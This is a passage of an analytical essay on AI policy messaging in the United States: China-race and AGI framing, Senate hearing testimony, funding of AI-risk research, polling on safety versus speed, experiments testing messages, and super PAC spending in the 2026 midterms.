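Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats for their own gain. Liu's article includes a story that fits this description well. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

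Liu accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it. President Biden's senior advisers seem to have been among them, since they restricted chip sales that would have made American companies a lot of money.

### AGI as a reason to stop arguing

Companies can also use the promise of AGI to end a debate, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Its chapter *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the mixing of economic and security goals as "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support. A companion chapter calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments." If a technology will soon solve every problem, any expense or harm from building it looks acceptable, and nobody has to explain how it will solve a particular one.

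The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, who played down data centers' harm to the climate, arguing that people weren't organized to solve climate change anyway and that AI had a better chance of solving it. The chapter also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The program failed to meet its goals.

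Advocates of caution face the same criticism. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about extinction make AI seem more powerful than it is, which attracts investors and gives officials a reason to keep it from China. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic somewhat supports this argument.

The critique is weaker where it assumes that AGI is mostly a marketing story. The chapter cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI systems have since become able to complete much longer tasks, which makes AGI harder to dismiss as a distraction. It is still fair to ask anyone who promises AGI which problem it will solve, and when.

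### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped statements from about 15 hours of the testimony by theme. Industry witnesses often expressed three ideas, and senators repeated them: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and the success of American AI companies promotes American values.

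Some claims were later repeated without their qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." People outside industry also made large promises. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, valued AGI at at least $14 quadrillion.

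Leach presents the senators as taking up the industry's ideas, but the order of events doesn't always fit. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle," but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, four months earlier. Senators and executives may just have shared a way of talking about technology. Leach also gives inconsistent totals, counting 21 witnesses in one place and ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in another, so it is unclear how far industry representatives outnumbered everyone else.

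A legislator can accept that AI is inevitable and enormously valuable and still want the power to block a particular model. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he didn't expect a pause in AI development, but that September he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that a new oversight body license the most capable models. Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing.

### Who pays for the warnings

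Much of the money for research on AI risk has come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer reports that the foundation funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the think tank RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

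Another large donor is Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

These funders support more than one message. People who had worked at the Georgetown center helped design Biden's export controls, and a report from the center concluded that America and China were in a race to build AGI. So a foundation worried about catastrophe has also helped pay for the race framing. The same foundation is the main funder of *Transformer*, as Liu discloses, so it also pays for much of the best reporting on how the industry promotes its message.

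Companies can also gain from warnings. A developer that calls its technology dangerous implies that it is powerful, and one that has already hired a large safety team may welcome rules that force competitors to do the same.

### What a speaker's interest can tell us

We should be more careful about claims we can't check when the speaker has an interest in our believing them. If a company says that its unreleased model is safe, or that secret information shows China is about to overtake it, we have to rely on its honesty, which many Americans don't trust. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

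A company's financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Nvidia and Anthropic hold opposite views on export controls, and both have money at stake. If that were enough to refute a view, both would be wrong, yet one must be closer to the truth. The sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. Government tests of Chinese models, for example, are a better guide to America's lead than either company's statements.

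Statements against a speaker's interest are usually more credible. Anthropic gains little commercially when its head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, warns of human extinction. His warning is still imperfect evidence, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to choose a career in alignment.

### What Americans say in polls

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety and speed, large majorities choose safety. The table compares two Fox News polls of registered voters with two September polls of adults. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) report the Fox News results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago.

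| Poll | People asked | Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% | About 20% |
| Fox News, May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% | 19% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 8% too slowly |
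| Quinnipiac, released September 30, 2026 | Not given here | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support | 9% oppose |

These questions make caution fairly easy to choose, because "carefully" is an attractive word and the first Fox News question omits what would happen if China got ahead. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a harder test. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter regulation and told them that it might cause the US to lose its lead over China. A majority still preferred stricter regulation.

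Mentioning China seems to reduce support for caution in some polls. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that a plurality of Americans considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger to their safety than rapid development at home. The group concluded that this threat could "soften support for restrictions." But it also found that only a minority wanted rapid development, and people can fear Chinese leadership more than American AI while still wanting rules for American AI.

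Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, based on a survey from June 22 to 28, 2026, finds that most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for the US to lead in AI. Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought it already did, and larger shares of both parties said China was ahead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports strong support for staying ahead, but notes that Americans made DeepSeek's chatbot the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. People who want the US to lead may not feel they must avoid Chinese products.

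The AP-NORC poll provides the clearest comparison of priorities. It asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth highly, while about half did so for innovation and slightly fewer for competing with countries like China. This suggests that prosperity is a more popular reason for developing AI than competing with other countries, and that people would welcome a promise of growth more if it came with job protection.

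People also worry more about some AI risks than others. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might threaten human survival. When asked which of two dangers worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Misuse may therefore be an easier place for an advocate to start than loss of control, though Nate Soares's objection to stopping there still applies.

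#### Party and age

In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. The parties were much closer on what regulation should put first. In the May Fox News poll, 77% of Republicans, 82% of independents and 83% of Democrats chose protecting the public over innovation. A Republican candidate therefore risks little by supporting safeguards in general.

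International agreements are more divisive, so an advocate would find it harder to win support for a treaty with China than for safety tests in California. In the same Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and about the same share of Republicans favored acting alone.

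Whether younger or older people are more cautious about AI depends on the question. In the December Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than older voters to support a slower pace, and in the AP-NORC poll they were also more concerned about speed than people over 60. But in May, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

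#### What the polls leave uncertain

Small changes in a question can produce different political lessons. Three polls in September 2026 asked which party would handle AI better:

- Quinnipiac gave Democrats a 13-point lead among registered voters, 42% to 29%.
- AP-NORC found the parties almost level among adults, with 23% trusting Democrats more and 21% trusting Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither.
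- A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

Some of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, which would have pushed people with weak opinions to name a party.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also produced a widely quoted figure from the campaign. In its *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a voluntary audit to government approval of every model, and Trump himself said in November that he didn't mind guardrails.

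Some poll sponsors also have a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative in its June poll, and that overriding state laws was the least popular proposal. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so it had a reason to choose questions that would produce this answer. But the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to race for AGI, sponsored a 2025 study with Gallup that also found majorities in favor of regulation and independent testing. The sponsors' interests are therefore unlikely to fully explain the support for safety rules.

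The more serious limitation is that none of this measures how much people care. People can tell a pollster that companies should slow down without giving anything up. Someone who wants stricter rules for AI may still vote based on grocery prices, and may change their mind if slower development means waiting for a new medicine.

### Experiments that test the messages

Polls can show what people believe, but to measure a message's effect, researchers need to give different messages to similar groups of people. If they assign the messages at random, any large difference between the groups afterward is probably due to what people read.

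Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best test of the extinction message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a threat to humanity, described harms it was already causing, such as bias, or described its benefits.

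Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whatever they read.

The experiments are good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also partly support Soares's advice to talk openly about extinction, since doing so did not have that effect. But concern is not the same as support for a policy, and reading a few headlines is not much like hearing months of campaigning in which opponents answer back. The experiments also don't test the AI Now Institute's complaint that talk of extinction narrows debate among policymakers, who have limited time and can pass only a few bills.

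Researchers have tested messages about an AI race much less. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Some read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, some read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others read an appeal to humanity's common interests. A control group read none of these. Everyone then said whether they supported more military AI and whether they supported cooperation with China.

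The messages mostly had little effect. The clearest exception was the warning about an arms race, which lowered support for spending more on military AI, while the call to stay ahead of China didn't clearly raise it. Many people saw no contradiction between investing in military AI and cooperating with China, which may be why neither message changed their views much.

That result is suggestive, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Dividing 2,000 people into four groups leaves about 500 in each, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly six percentage points. The public also knew far less about AI in 2018, and millions of Americans had not yet downloaded a Chinese chatbot. A new experiment should compare messages about prosperity, China, misuse and loss of control, then ask participants about a specific law and its costs. It should repeat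 the questions a month later, because people often forget what they have read.

### Whether the same messages move lawmakers

Lawmakers may respond differently from voters because they hear from lobbyists every week and have to defend their decisions to donors and party leaders. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that Washington had an "open secret": "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

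Arguments about competition with China have had less predictable effects on lawmaking. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation despite such arguments. They may have helped defeat California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, but nobody can tell how much they influenced Governor Newsom's veto.

The China argument may be more effective at discouraging international cooperation. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill event and called for countries to work together on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such attacks may lead a legislator to support safety testing at home but say nothing about a treaty.

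Chinese officials and researchers also hear these messages. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails to argue for them. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a slogan meant for Congress can weaken the people in China whom American negotiators would most like to deal with.

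The best experiment on American lawmakers tested how to get their attention. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story and emails that gave expert information both drew more engagement than a plain message, and stories worked about as well as expertise. However, clicking on a link is weak evidence that a legislator would vote for a bill, and members of Congress with specialist staff may be harder to impress than part-time state legislators.

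Other evidence about lawmakers comes mainly from advocates such as AE Studio and Soares. Their accounts support different conclusions, but both could be accurate because lawmakers differ.

### The 2026 midterms

Both sides spent money on their messages in the midterm elections, much of it through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-AI group, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with support from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority," according to Transformer. Meta started two super PACs, one focused on AI policy in California and the other on candidates for state office.

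Supporters of safeguards also received company money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. Leading the Future had raised far more, but voters could reasonably ask about commercial motives on both sides.

Political advertisements don't always mention the issue their sponsors care about. The political committee Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked his earlier work for the data company Palantir and the company's contracts with the federal immigration agency. This was probably a sensible choice in a Democratic primary, where immigration enforcement was deeply unpopular. Because the advertisements focused on immigration, votes in the race can't be treated as votes on the RAISE Act. The choice also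 suggests that the committee's strategists didn't expect to win by arguing for lighter AI regulation.

The national result is also hard to interpret. Democrats won the House, but they already led by 12 points in the September 29 Quinnipiac poll, and their largest advantage was on health care. On AI, 16% of voters had no opinion about which party would do better, more than on any of the other six issues in the poll. A candidate with a popular position on AI could have lost for unrelated reasons.

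Campaigns could learn more by running an advertisement about AI in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with votes elsewhere. Committees with $100 million to spend could easily afford this, though they would have little reason to publish a result that helped their opponents.
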